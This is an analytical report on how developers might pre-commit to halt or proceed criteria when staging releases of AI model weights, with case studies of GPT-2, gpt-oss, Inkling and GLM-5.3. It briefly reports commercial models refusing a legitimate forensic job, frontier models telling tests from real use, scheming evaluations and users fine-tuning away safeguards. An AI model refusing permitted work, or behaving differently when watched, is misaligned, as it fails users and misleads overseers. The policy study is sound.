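# Pre-specified halt and proceed criteria for staged releases of AI model weights

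## Staged weight release and the decision between stages

A staged release is a plan to make an AI model available in steps, each wider or less restricted than the last, with time between steps to see what people do with it. Some plans end with the developer publishing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

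Between stages of a release, the developer has to decide whether to proceed to the next one. It can decide as it goes, using whatever evidence it has by then, or it can write down beforehand what it would need to see to proceed and what would make it stop. Doctors who run clinical trials have used such criteria for decades, and some AI developers have begun to make similar public promises.

### Stages by size and stages by access

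Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks the ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. Staged release is near the closed end. The developer releases the system gradually over a predetermined time and uses the time between stages to watch for misuse and study possible harms.

The stages can differ in model size. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it released in four sizes, smallest first. If a small model causes problems, the developer can withhold the larger ones but can't recall the weights it has already published. If the small model causes no problems, that is also only weak evidence that a larger, more capable one won't.

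The steps can instead differ in the kind of access they give. With hosted access, people use the model on the provider's servers, through a chat window or through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. With hosted fine-tuning, they can also train the model further on their own data, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. With a download, they have their own copy of the weights.

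*A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets out a release plan from Thinking Machines, a company that both offers hosted fine-tuning and publishes weights. Each step has a different purpose. Defenders with early access can find weaknesses and patch their systems. Vetted defenders who can fine-tune the model can build tools that detect and block attacks. Monitored public access lets the company see patterns of misuse before it removes the controls. Fine-tuning allows worse misuse than plain hosted use, so it is riskier, but it also better shows what people could do with downloaded weights.

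To define a stage, the developer has to state what it makes available, to whom and for how long. The audience can change while the kind of access stays the same. In June 2026, OpenAI at first limited its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Duration also matters. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares this case with four other releases. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

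### What a halt can prevent

A developer who hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of requests, cut off an account, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer has none of them over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove the safeguards and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later, but no one can withdraw them after release, an asymmetry that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat as a defining feature of open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

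To halt means to abandon the next stage unless the developer adopts a new rule. A halt does not undo the previous stage. While the model is still hosted, the developer can separately withdraw access, but users keep whatever they have already obtained from the model. Once the weights are public, there is no further stage to halt, and the developer can no longer withdraw access. If the developer discovers a danger even a day later, it has to rely on others, such as defenders who patch their systems in time.

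A leak can end a hosted stage early. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image model Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked twelve days into the hosted period. After a leak, the developer can no longer decide whether to release the weights, so any staged release plan depends on the developer keeping them secure for as long as the stages last.

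### An invented release

A hypothetical developer plans to release a new model in three stages. It gives 200 vetted organisations hosted access for four weeks, then opens hosted access to the public, with fine-tuning, for eight weeks, and finally publishes the weights. This example, whose numbers are also invented, provides one case for testing each part of a rule.

The plan contains two decisions, at the end of week 4 and at the end of week 12. Each time the developer can proceed to the next stage, hold at the present stage to gather more evidence, or halt. Wrongly proceeding is harder to undo the second time. The developer can switch off fine-tuning the same afternoon if it wrongly opens the model to the public in week 5, but it can do nothing about copies of the weights if it wrongly publishes them in week 13.

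### What the rule has to contain

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists mandatory staged release as a policy option on its page *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A note on the page quotes a commenter, Anthony Barrett, who would have developers withhold weights until after a restricted stage "where no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a sufficient time period". Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe a similar step in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, in which the developer starts with hosted access and releases the weights if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk.

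Both are sensible, but neither would settle a hard case. Suppose that in week 9 of the invented release, 30 users try to train away the model's refusals, and three succeed before the developer's monitoring catches them (these numbers are also invented). A developer eager to publish and a critic could disagree in good faith about whether this is a substantial harm or evidence that the monitoring works, and about whether eight weeks are sufficient. Barrett's wording supports neither side over the other. Thinking Machines acknowledges the same gap. The company leaves open what evidence should justify moving on, how uncertainty should affect the decision and what changes should pause progress, and it promises stop conditions later.

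A release rule is meant to fill that gap. It is a statement, written before a stage begins, of what the developer must observe to proceed to the next stage and what causes a halt. It has six parts:

- Endpoints: the observations that count towards the decision. Successful removal of safeguards through fine-tuning could be one.
- Thresholds: the value of each endpoint at which the decision changes.
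- Observation period: how long the developer watches before it decides.
- Action for each outcome: proceed, hold or halt for every result that can occur, including the result that the evidence is too thin to tell.
- Adjudicator: the person or body that decides whether the results meet the conditions.
- Procedure for amendment: who may change the rule, at what point, and how they announce the change.

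The hypothetical developer has so far set only the observation period, which is four weeks before the decision on public access and eight weeks before the decision on the weights. For any part of the criteria it leaves blank, the developer keeps the discretion to decide, after seeing the results, what counts and what to do.

Without an amendment procedure, a developer could end a halt by adopting a new rule the next day. Some rule changes are legitimate, because circumstances can change in twelve weeks. Commey would have developers define in advance what reopens a release decision, and names new foreign weights, a material fall in the cost of running models, the observed removal of guardrails, and a failure to deploy promised protections. New weights from a competitor might justify revisiting a halt, while evidence that users are removing guardrails might justify stopping a release that was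 otherwise going ahead.

### Two ways to decide wrongly

A false proceed is going on when the next stage is unacceptably risky. A false halt is stopping when it is not.

A false proceed at the last step can enable harm by unskilled attackers as well as skilled ones. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like the developer's own, and they emphasize how these groups interact. A professional team removes the safeguards once and republishes the model, and ordinary users download it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks before release and concluded that it posed no substantially greater danger than existing models,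 so the appearance of these versions does not prove that the release was a false proceed. It does suggest that a developer should not count removable safeguards among its reasons to proceed.

A false halt forgoes the benefits of releasing the weights. Some research on the inner workings of models requires the parameters, which hosted access does not provide. Organisations whose data must stay on their own premises can run an open-weight model there, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt one to their language. Tse and colleagues list further benefits: competition, independent checks on developers' claims, and access for countries that would otherwise depend on a few foreign firms.

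In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download, was reconstructing a break-in from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its team first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because their safeguards treated the material as offensive. The team then finished the job with the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure. Commey, who describes the case, cautions that estimating how often such refusals happen would require matched trials. The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly on the ground that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Their letter is covered in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

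Commey's welfare model has a place for both errors. The social value of a release policy is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where b is the flow of benefits at time t, H is the flow of harm, ρ is the rate at which later effects count for less, and I is a one-time loss that stems from the impossibility of recalling copies. A false halt gives up b. A false proceed brings more H than the developer reckoned with, and at the last step it brings I as well, which no later change of mind can recover.

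The benefit lost to a false halt depends on who would have found a substitute anyway. In Commey's model, an actor without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt), so immediate release adds q·e^(−λt) to that actor's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the model is to them. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At one year, release adds about 0.39q for the attackers and 0.50q for the defenders, so withholding the weights would have held back the defenders more. Opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get the capability, would gain nearly all of q. These rates are illustrative, and Commey lists the real times to a substitute among the quantities that nobody has measured.

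A false halt is only partly reversible, because the developer can publish the weights later but cannot recover the lost time. It is also harder to discover than a mistaken release. Harm after publication can leave traces, whereas nobody sees the research that a withheld model would have supported, or learns that the feared misuse would never have happened. The developer may have little reason to look, because revenue from hosted access continues whether or not the restriction protects anyone. Commey also notes an incentive to publish, since publishing can build an ecosystem around the developer's model or undercut a competitor's product while other people bear the harm from misuse.

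### Whether staging is worth the trouble

One argument for skipping the stages is that few releases advance the frontier by much. If people can already download a model that is about as capable, new weights add little marginal risk (the risk beyond what existing models and tools make possible), and weeks of hosted access delay the benefits while providing very little information. A developer has even less to learn from a narrow first release if it has tested its model thoroughly, has left a margin for error and monitors its users well.

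Thinking Machines decided to publish the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small because it concluded that they were not likely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It reached this conclusion after running its own tests, giving four outside organisations early access, and doing adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to reveal what a model can do once its safeguards are gone.

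Competition strengthens the doubt. Özcan and colleagues observe that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. In such a market, one developer's halt may do little more than delay its own model.

The argument is strongest for models that stay hosted, because the developer can later fix problems it missed. Once weights are released, the developer can't recall them to fix what the tests missed. Tests do miss problems, and Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each release looked acceptable on its own. Near a dangerous capability, a small advance may be enough to make an attack feasible. The lack of a catastrophe so far is little reassurance,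 and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) does not treat it as evidence of safety while capabilities are advancing this fast.

DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 accommodates both positions, according to the summary in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese technology news report. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model weaker than the strongest open-weight model. If a model is at or above that level but short of the world frontier, DeepSeek must test it without guardrails and consider a staged release. At the frontier, it may not publish weights unless it can show, and has documented, a sufficient margin of safety. The middle tier seems about the right place for staging, which would waste effort on the many models that change little but is worthwhile for the few that might change more.

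Stages can also buy defenders time, though how much depends on how fast they use it. Commey counts a head start as real only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a constant rate μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the probability of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The invented developer's window is twelve weeks, or 0.23 years. With Commey's attacker rate of 0.95 and an invented μ of 4 (an average of three months to deploy), the probability is about 55 per cent. With a μ of 1 (an average of a year), it is about 19 per cent. Both figures make the plan look better than it is, because the public, including attackers, has hosted access from week 5.

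Those weeks would help defenders even if the publication date were fixed in advance. But the stages can serve as evidence only if some result could lead the developer to withhold the weights. Thinking Machines accepts this for its own plan, in which the stages may end without the weights being released for download.

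## What developers stated in advance, from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

Developers have staged or delayed weight releases on safety grounds since 2019. OpenAI later published the weights of GPT-2 and its 2025 open model, as did Thinking Machines with Inkling and the Chinese developer Z.ai with GLM-5.3. All four decisions to publish may have been right, but since none of these cases ended in a halt, only the developers' prior commitments can show whether worse results would have led to a different decision.

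The date of each statement therefore matters as much as its content. When a developer gives its reason together with its decision, the reason can be sincere and correct, but readers still can't tell what the developer would have done with different results. Some developers may also have had unpublished internal rules. Those could bind their own staff, but outsiders could not check whether the developer had followed them.

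### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it feared people would use the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but it hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

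The February announcement contained no condition for publishing the full model. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It had not yet announced a staged release; MIT Technology Review dates that to May, when OpenAI switched from withholding the model to releasing it in increasing sizes. OpenAI published four versions in February, May, August and November 2019, with 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million parameters by its later count. From May it also shared the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security, so some outsiders could study the full model about six months before its public release.

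With the second version, in May, OpenAI published some of the factors it had weighed:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much of the work humans still did in producing the text
- how likely others were to replicate and publish such a model, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, and experts' inferences about uses nobody could observe
- proofs of concept, such as a version that wrote product reviews
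- the strength of demand for beneficial uses
- the views of stakeholders and experts

Several of these seven factors could serve as endpoints, but OpenAI used them to explain a decision it had already made and gave none of them a threshold or a weight. Strong demand and fast replication favour release, while evidence of misuse counts against it, so a reader who knew the result on all seven could not have worked out the decision. OpenAI did assess the 355-million-parameter version on two of them. It judged the misuse risk higher than for the smallest model and substantially lower than for the largest, and it believed that many others could already train something similar. It promised to share its "heuristics for release decisions" at the six-month mark.

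In August 2019, OpenAI released the third version of GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, and a long report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which did not settle the company's heuristics for release. OpenAI also made its most specific advance statement that month. It planned to release the full model "in a few months", but thought it plausible that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It did not specify which findings or how much misuse would be enough, or whether it would then delay the release or withhold the weights.

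Four partners were at work by then. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism (CTEC) studied how extremists could misuse the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect text from versions of the model fine-tuned on a particular subject.

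In early results from Cornell, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A human had picked some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation operation would work. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. It also estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to be useful in practice, and that existing methods reached the low to mid 90s, and less after fine-tuning.

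In November OpenAI published the full model with a list of findings. Cornell's credibility scores, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release, whereas in August the credibility of the text itself had made it more cautious. Both readings of the data are reasonable, but a rule would have had to specify in advance whether to use the score or the increase.

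The size of the gain also depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, over four times the 0.19-point gain over the 774-million version that OpenAI cited. The smaller number is the relevant one if the 774-million version is already public, as it was by November, but it was public because OpenAI had released it. A developer who divides a release into enough steps can find that every step adds little. Tse and colleagues warn about small risks accumulating, and this is how they can accumulate within a single release.

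The detection results are a clearer example of a measurement that did not determine the release decision. OpenAI's new detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. The company considered this too low for a detector to work on its own, as it had its August figures, but released the model anyway. One of its reasons was that access to the full model would help researchers build better detectors. This argument has some support, since OpenAI found that training on a larger model's text made detection more accurate and robust. Still, someone who had read the August figures as a standard for release would have expected OpenAI to withhold the model.

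The adverse finding came from CTEC, whose researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plan. This finding did not change the plan, and OpenAI did not explain how much worse it would have had to be to do so. CTEC also found, more reassuringly, that automated detection, although inaccurate, could give an expert reasonable suspicion that an actor was generating text by machine.

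OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code or documentation for doing so, and no actual instances. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI's other stated reason for the release was to give the community a test case of a full staged release. It said it had kept to its plan even though others had published larger models since August. Completing the test case is an odd criterion because it favours publication whatever the stages reveal. A staged release that ended at 774 million parameters would also have been a test case, perhaps a more instructive one.

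None of this suggests that publishing GPT-2 was a mistake. The stages gave outside researchers time to do work that might not have happened otherwise, and OpenAI concluded that both the stages and the partnerships were worth repeating. Competitors also did not immediately undo OpenAI's restraint in 2019, whereas they did after gpt-oss. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a model of the full size. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged approaches.

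### OpenAI's postponement of 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company was postponing the imminent release of an open-weight language model to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said he did not know how long this would take and pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

Altman did not name the tests or say which results would lead OpenAI to publish the model, wait longer or abandon the release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already set capability thresholds for all its models, but he did not tie the delay to it. The company published the model as gpt-oss in August, after its adversarial fine-tuning study.

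Unlike a fixed hold, an open-ended one lets the developer take as long as the tests require. But an outsider who saw the hold end could not tell whether the model had passed a test it could have failed.

### Inkling and the standard behind it

In July 2026, when the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small were already public, Thinking Machines published a post explaining its reasoning about the models in more detail than OpenAI had offered in July 2025. For both models, the company asked only whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

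The company's internal tests had three parts. The first tested what the models knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of misuse, including direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model used software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, across 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three, the models performed in line with other open-weight models.

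Four outside organisations had early access to the models. Scale AI looked for general violations of the models' behaviour policy. Handshake AI tested how the models treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking capabilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. Depending on the test, they found either no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had.

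Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of weapons and hacking capabilities. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help on these tasks. Because a model can be easier to misuse than its rivals without being more capable, the company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility made harmful capabilities easier to reach.

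Thinking Machines applied a real standard consistently. The standard rightly focuses on marginal risk and includes a test that assumes the safeguards will fail. It is still unclear how large a difference would have counted as "material" and which models were compared. A more serious limitation is that readers learned the standard only after the company had decided that its models met it.

The standard also does not bind Thinking Machines in later releases. The company stressed that its models were not the most capable at the frontier, and that its approach would have to change as they came closer to it. For those later models, it proposed the stages described in the previous section, along with direct access to the weights for vetted safety researchers. It holds that each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports doing so, and that the developer should choose the most open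 option the evidence supports.

Two developers could both follow this principle and disagree about every release. Thinking Machines makes the readiness of society's defences one of its two conditions for release, but it has not said how it would measure that readiness. It also admits gaps about evidence, uncertainty and pauses. It has promised to include stop conditions in a fuller framework as it learns from Inkling and future models. Waiting is reasonable for a company that has just started publishing weights, because early thresholds would be partly guesswork, but any model it releases before the framework appears will go out without one.

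Thinking Machines also wants the stages to move quickly, because defences built against one generation of models may not help against the next. This is a good argument for short stages, but they will often force the company to decide with little evidence, and the proposal does not yet cover such decisions.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week evaluation

Z.ai is the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments, but the model's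 skill still developed faster than the company expected, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, told Reuters he saw this as the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

Accounts differ on who could use the model in those two weeks. Axios describes a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. SemiAnalysis, quoting Z.ai's launch notice, says the model was available from the start through Z.ai's API and two of its coding products. Both accounts may be true if the partners had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. Partners can report what the model is able to do, but open hosted access would also have shown Z.ai what people tried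 to do with it.

Z.ai promised in its launch notice that the weights "will be publicly available soon in two weeks", which gave the length of the stage and, in effect, its outcome. On 25 August, while the evaluation was still running, Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported that the release was due that Friday. Z.ai published the weights that day, 28 August. Announcing a date makes a halt more awkward but does not rule one out.

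In one sentence of its release statement, Z.ai said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before publishing GLM-5.3 because of the model's advanced hacking skills. The statement, as it appears in IT之家's Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), includes no findings from the evaluation, and neither does the model card. The card gives scores on 16 benchmarks, several of them for hacking, and describes in detail how Z.ai ran the tests, including the time limits. These scores measure the model's capability, but they do not show what Z.ai looked for in the two weeks, who judged the results, or whether anything changed as a consequence.

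*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Without a release criterion, critics like him could disagree with Z.ai about whether to publish such models at all, but not about whether GLM-5.3 had passed one.

It is also unclear how much the two-week delay could achieve. Z.ai acknowledged that its control would end once the weights were public, so stronger controls on its servers could protect only the hosted model. The delay may have done more for defenders. Z.ai claimed its models had found over 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for more. But under Commey's formula, defenders have only about a 14 per cent chance of being ready within two weeks, compared with 55 per cent for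 the twelve weeks of the invented release. This calculation uses the same attacker rate as before and an invented average of three months for defenders to deploy their protection.

Z.ai attached one precise condition to the weights, in the licence. Companies that offer the model to others as a hosted service must first pass a security review by Z.ai if they and their affiliates have combined revenue above 10 billion dollars over twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The condition therefore has a set threshold and a designated judge, which the release decision lacked. However, it applies only to very large cloud companies, which are probably among the users least likely to attack anyone, and not to smaller hosts or private users. The model's download page has since listed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37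 compressed versions made by other people.

The risk management framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai produced with Concordia AI, lists three Z.ai employees among its contributors. It appeared in November 2026, more than two months after the release of GLM-5.3, too late to serve as the rule for that model.

### The cases against the six parts of a rule

The table below includes only what each developer stated publicly about a release before deciding to publish the weights. For GPT-2, it covers the last stage, where OpenAI had said the most. Inkling has no column because Thinking Machines published its standard after the weights. The table instead has a column for the company's proposal for later models.

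| Part of the rule | GPT-2, last stage (2019) | OpenAI's open model (2025) | Thinking Machines' proposal (2026) | GLM-5.3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Partly: partners' findings and misuse of the previous version | No: further tests, unnamed | Partly: broad questions about the model and society's defences | No: an evaluation, contents unnamed |
| Thresholds | No | No | No | No |
| Observation period | Partly: "a few months" | No: open-ended | No | Yes: two weeks |
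| Action for each outcome | Partly: evidence could change the plan | No | Partly: widen access only if the evidence supports it, and perhaps never publish | No: publication only |
| Adjudicator | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Procedure for amendment | No | No | No | No |

The only full "yes" is for a duration, which is the easiest part to promise because the developer can always keep it by waiting, whatever it finds in the meantime. Announcing a threshold is riskier because the developer may publicly miss it and then have to withhold a model it wants to release or explain why it is going ahead. That risk would be enough to explain the empty row, but so would uncertainty about where to set the threshold.

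Advance statements also did not improve steadily over the seven years. OpenAI's statement of August 2019 covers more of the table than Z.ai's of August 2026, although OpenAI's model was far weaker. Thinking Machines goes further than either in accepting that the stages may end without publication, but it has not yet applied its proposal to a model that was likely to go unpublished.

When a developer names no one to judge whether its criteria have been met, it makes that judgment itself. This need not be a defect if the rest of the rule is exact enough for anyone to apply, but these developers left most of it unspecified.

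The hypothetical developer from the previous section can avoid two of these problems before choosing any thresholds. It will publish its dated rule before the 200 vetted organisations get access in week 1. At weeks 4 and 12, it will publish its decision and the result for every endpoint in the rule, including results that count against the decision.

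## Writing the rule as an if-then commitment

The developers in the previous section did not say publicly what they would do with most of the results their stages could produce. An if-then commitment addresses this because it is a public promise to take a stated action if a stated capability or event appears. AI companies have made such promises since 2023, mainly to settle when a model needs stronger safeguards. These commitments also suit staged releases if they include a condition for going ahead.

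### A trigger, a response and time to act

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place. Otherwise, it delays deployment or development. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

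His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that this person could have a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps 50,000 dollars and six months, and that a substantial chance could mean one above 10 per cent. If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

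Nobody can test for this trigger directly, since the ideal experiment would have novices make real weapons. Karnofsky lists more practical substitutes. Novices can attempt similar laboratory work with harmless materials. A human expert can play the part of a future model over chat, which shows where advice helps most. The simplest option is for the developer to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the trigger, but if it does well, the developer needs a harder test to find out whether it is close.

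The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It aimed for the tests to give warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the dangerous level. If a model didn't trigger the tests, Anthropic could scale it up fourfold before the next round and still be below that level.

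Karnofsky points out that better prompting, fine-tuning or tools may give a model new capabilities after its developer has tested it. A developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw them after a later round of testing, so the safety margin has to cover whatever capabilities users manage to add for as long as the model is worth using.

An if-then commitment needs to define its response as carefully as its trigger. Google DeepMind promised in its 2024 framework that if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols". Because of that last option, the company could keep its promise without pausing deployment or development.

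For open models, Karnofsky sees a case for a blunter response, in which the developer does not publish the weights if the model has the trigger capability. He doesn't think this is right for every trigger. Some risks may justify stronger safeguards on a hosted model but not withholding the weights of an open one.

### Permission to proceed

Under an ordinary if-then commitment, the developer continues until something triggers the response. That is reasonable while the developer can still react to what it learns. Publishing the weights can't be undone, so the developer should have to justify it first. A release rule therefore needs a proceed condition as well as a halt condition, and failing to meet one does not mean the other has been met. Suppose the hypothetical developer reaches week 12 with no reports of serious misuse. The model may be harmless, or few people may have tried to misuse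 it, or the monitoring may have missed those who did.

The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains a rule of this kind for hacking. Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges and measures how often it solves them within ten attempts. If the rate is below 75 per cent in every category of challenge, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. If the rate reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and does not deploy the model until it has run harder tests, such as an attack on a realistic company network. Meta has to wait for those tests even though nobody has yet shown that the model is dangerous.

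Meta applies the test separately to each planned kind of release. For open weights and for hosted access with fine-tuning, it also fine-tunes the model to bring out its hacking skills. The same model could therefore qualify for hosted access without fine-tuning but not for open-weight release. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the mode of release changes.

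### When the evidence meets neither condition

Developers have taken opposite approaches to inconclusive evidence. OpenAI planned to release the full GPT-2 unless something gave it a reason not to, while Thinking Machines proposes to widen access only when the evidence supports it. The two approaches give the same answer when the results are clear:

| Result at the decision | Proceed unless harm is shown | Hold unless safety is shown |
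|---|---|---|
| Halt condition met | Halt | Halt |
| Proceed condition met, halt condition not met | Proceed | Proceed |
| Neither condition met | Proceed | Hold |

The last row matters a great deal because the developer controls how thoroughly it checks for harm. In a hypothetical example, users run 20 seriously harmful fine-tuning jobs during the public stage, and the developer reviews a random sample of all jobs. If it reviews 1 per cent of them, it has about an 82 per cent chance of finding none of the 20. If it reviews 10 per cent, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. Under "proceed unless harm is shown", a developer that reviews fewer jobs is much more likely to publish. Under "hold unless safety is shown", the same developer lacks the evidence to publish and has a reason to review more.

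The proceed condition has to be something a harmless model could meet, such as a stated result on stated tests. It can't be proof of safety, because Karnofsky accepts that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability entirely. A hold that required such proof would be permanent, with all the drawbacks of a false halt.

The right default also depends on how much each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability, given inconclusive evidence, that the next stage is unacceptably risky. Let L be the loss from proceeding in that case, and C the cost of a hold when the next stage would have been acceptable. If the hold would reveal the truth, proceeding at once is better only when

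p·L < (1 − p)·C, or equivalently p < C/(C + L)

At week 4, when a mistake is still largely reversible, L might be three times C, and the developer should proceed if p is below 25 per cent. At week 12, L might be 50 times C, and the developer should proceed only if p is below about 2 per cent. Both ratios are invented and debatable, but L is surely larger relative to C at week 12. So the developer can reasonably lean towards proceeding at week 4, provided it has made the observations it planned, and towards holding at week 12.

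The formula also implies that a hold should be short and have a purpose. C grows with every week of delay, so if four more weeks would not change anyone's estimate of p, waiting increases C without any benefit. The developer should therefore name the missing evidence when the hold begins, and the rule should limit how long the hold can last.

Inconclusive results are likely to be common for open weights. Tse and colleagues observe that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open weights than for a hosted model, because nobody can be sure how well the safeguards will survive further training. They divide models into three zones. The developer can keep hosting a model in the middle, yellow zone while evaluating whether to release the weights, and suspends or postpones the release of a model in the red zone. The yellow zone is in effect a hold, but a hold can still allow harm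 because the hypothetical developer's customers can keep fine-tuning the model during it. If the doubt concerns fine-tuning, the developer should restrict fine-tuning as well.

### Release by date and release by evidence

A developer can tie a release to a date, as Z.ai did when it promised the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks, or to what it finds about the model. Meta's plans for its Muse Spark models moved, at least in public, from a safety condition to a rough date. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta wanted to ensure that open versions of its coming models did not add new levels of safety risk. On 10 August, Meta announced that it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that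 the release was due "in the coming weeks".

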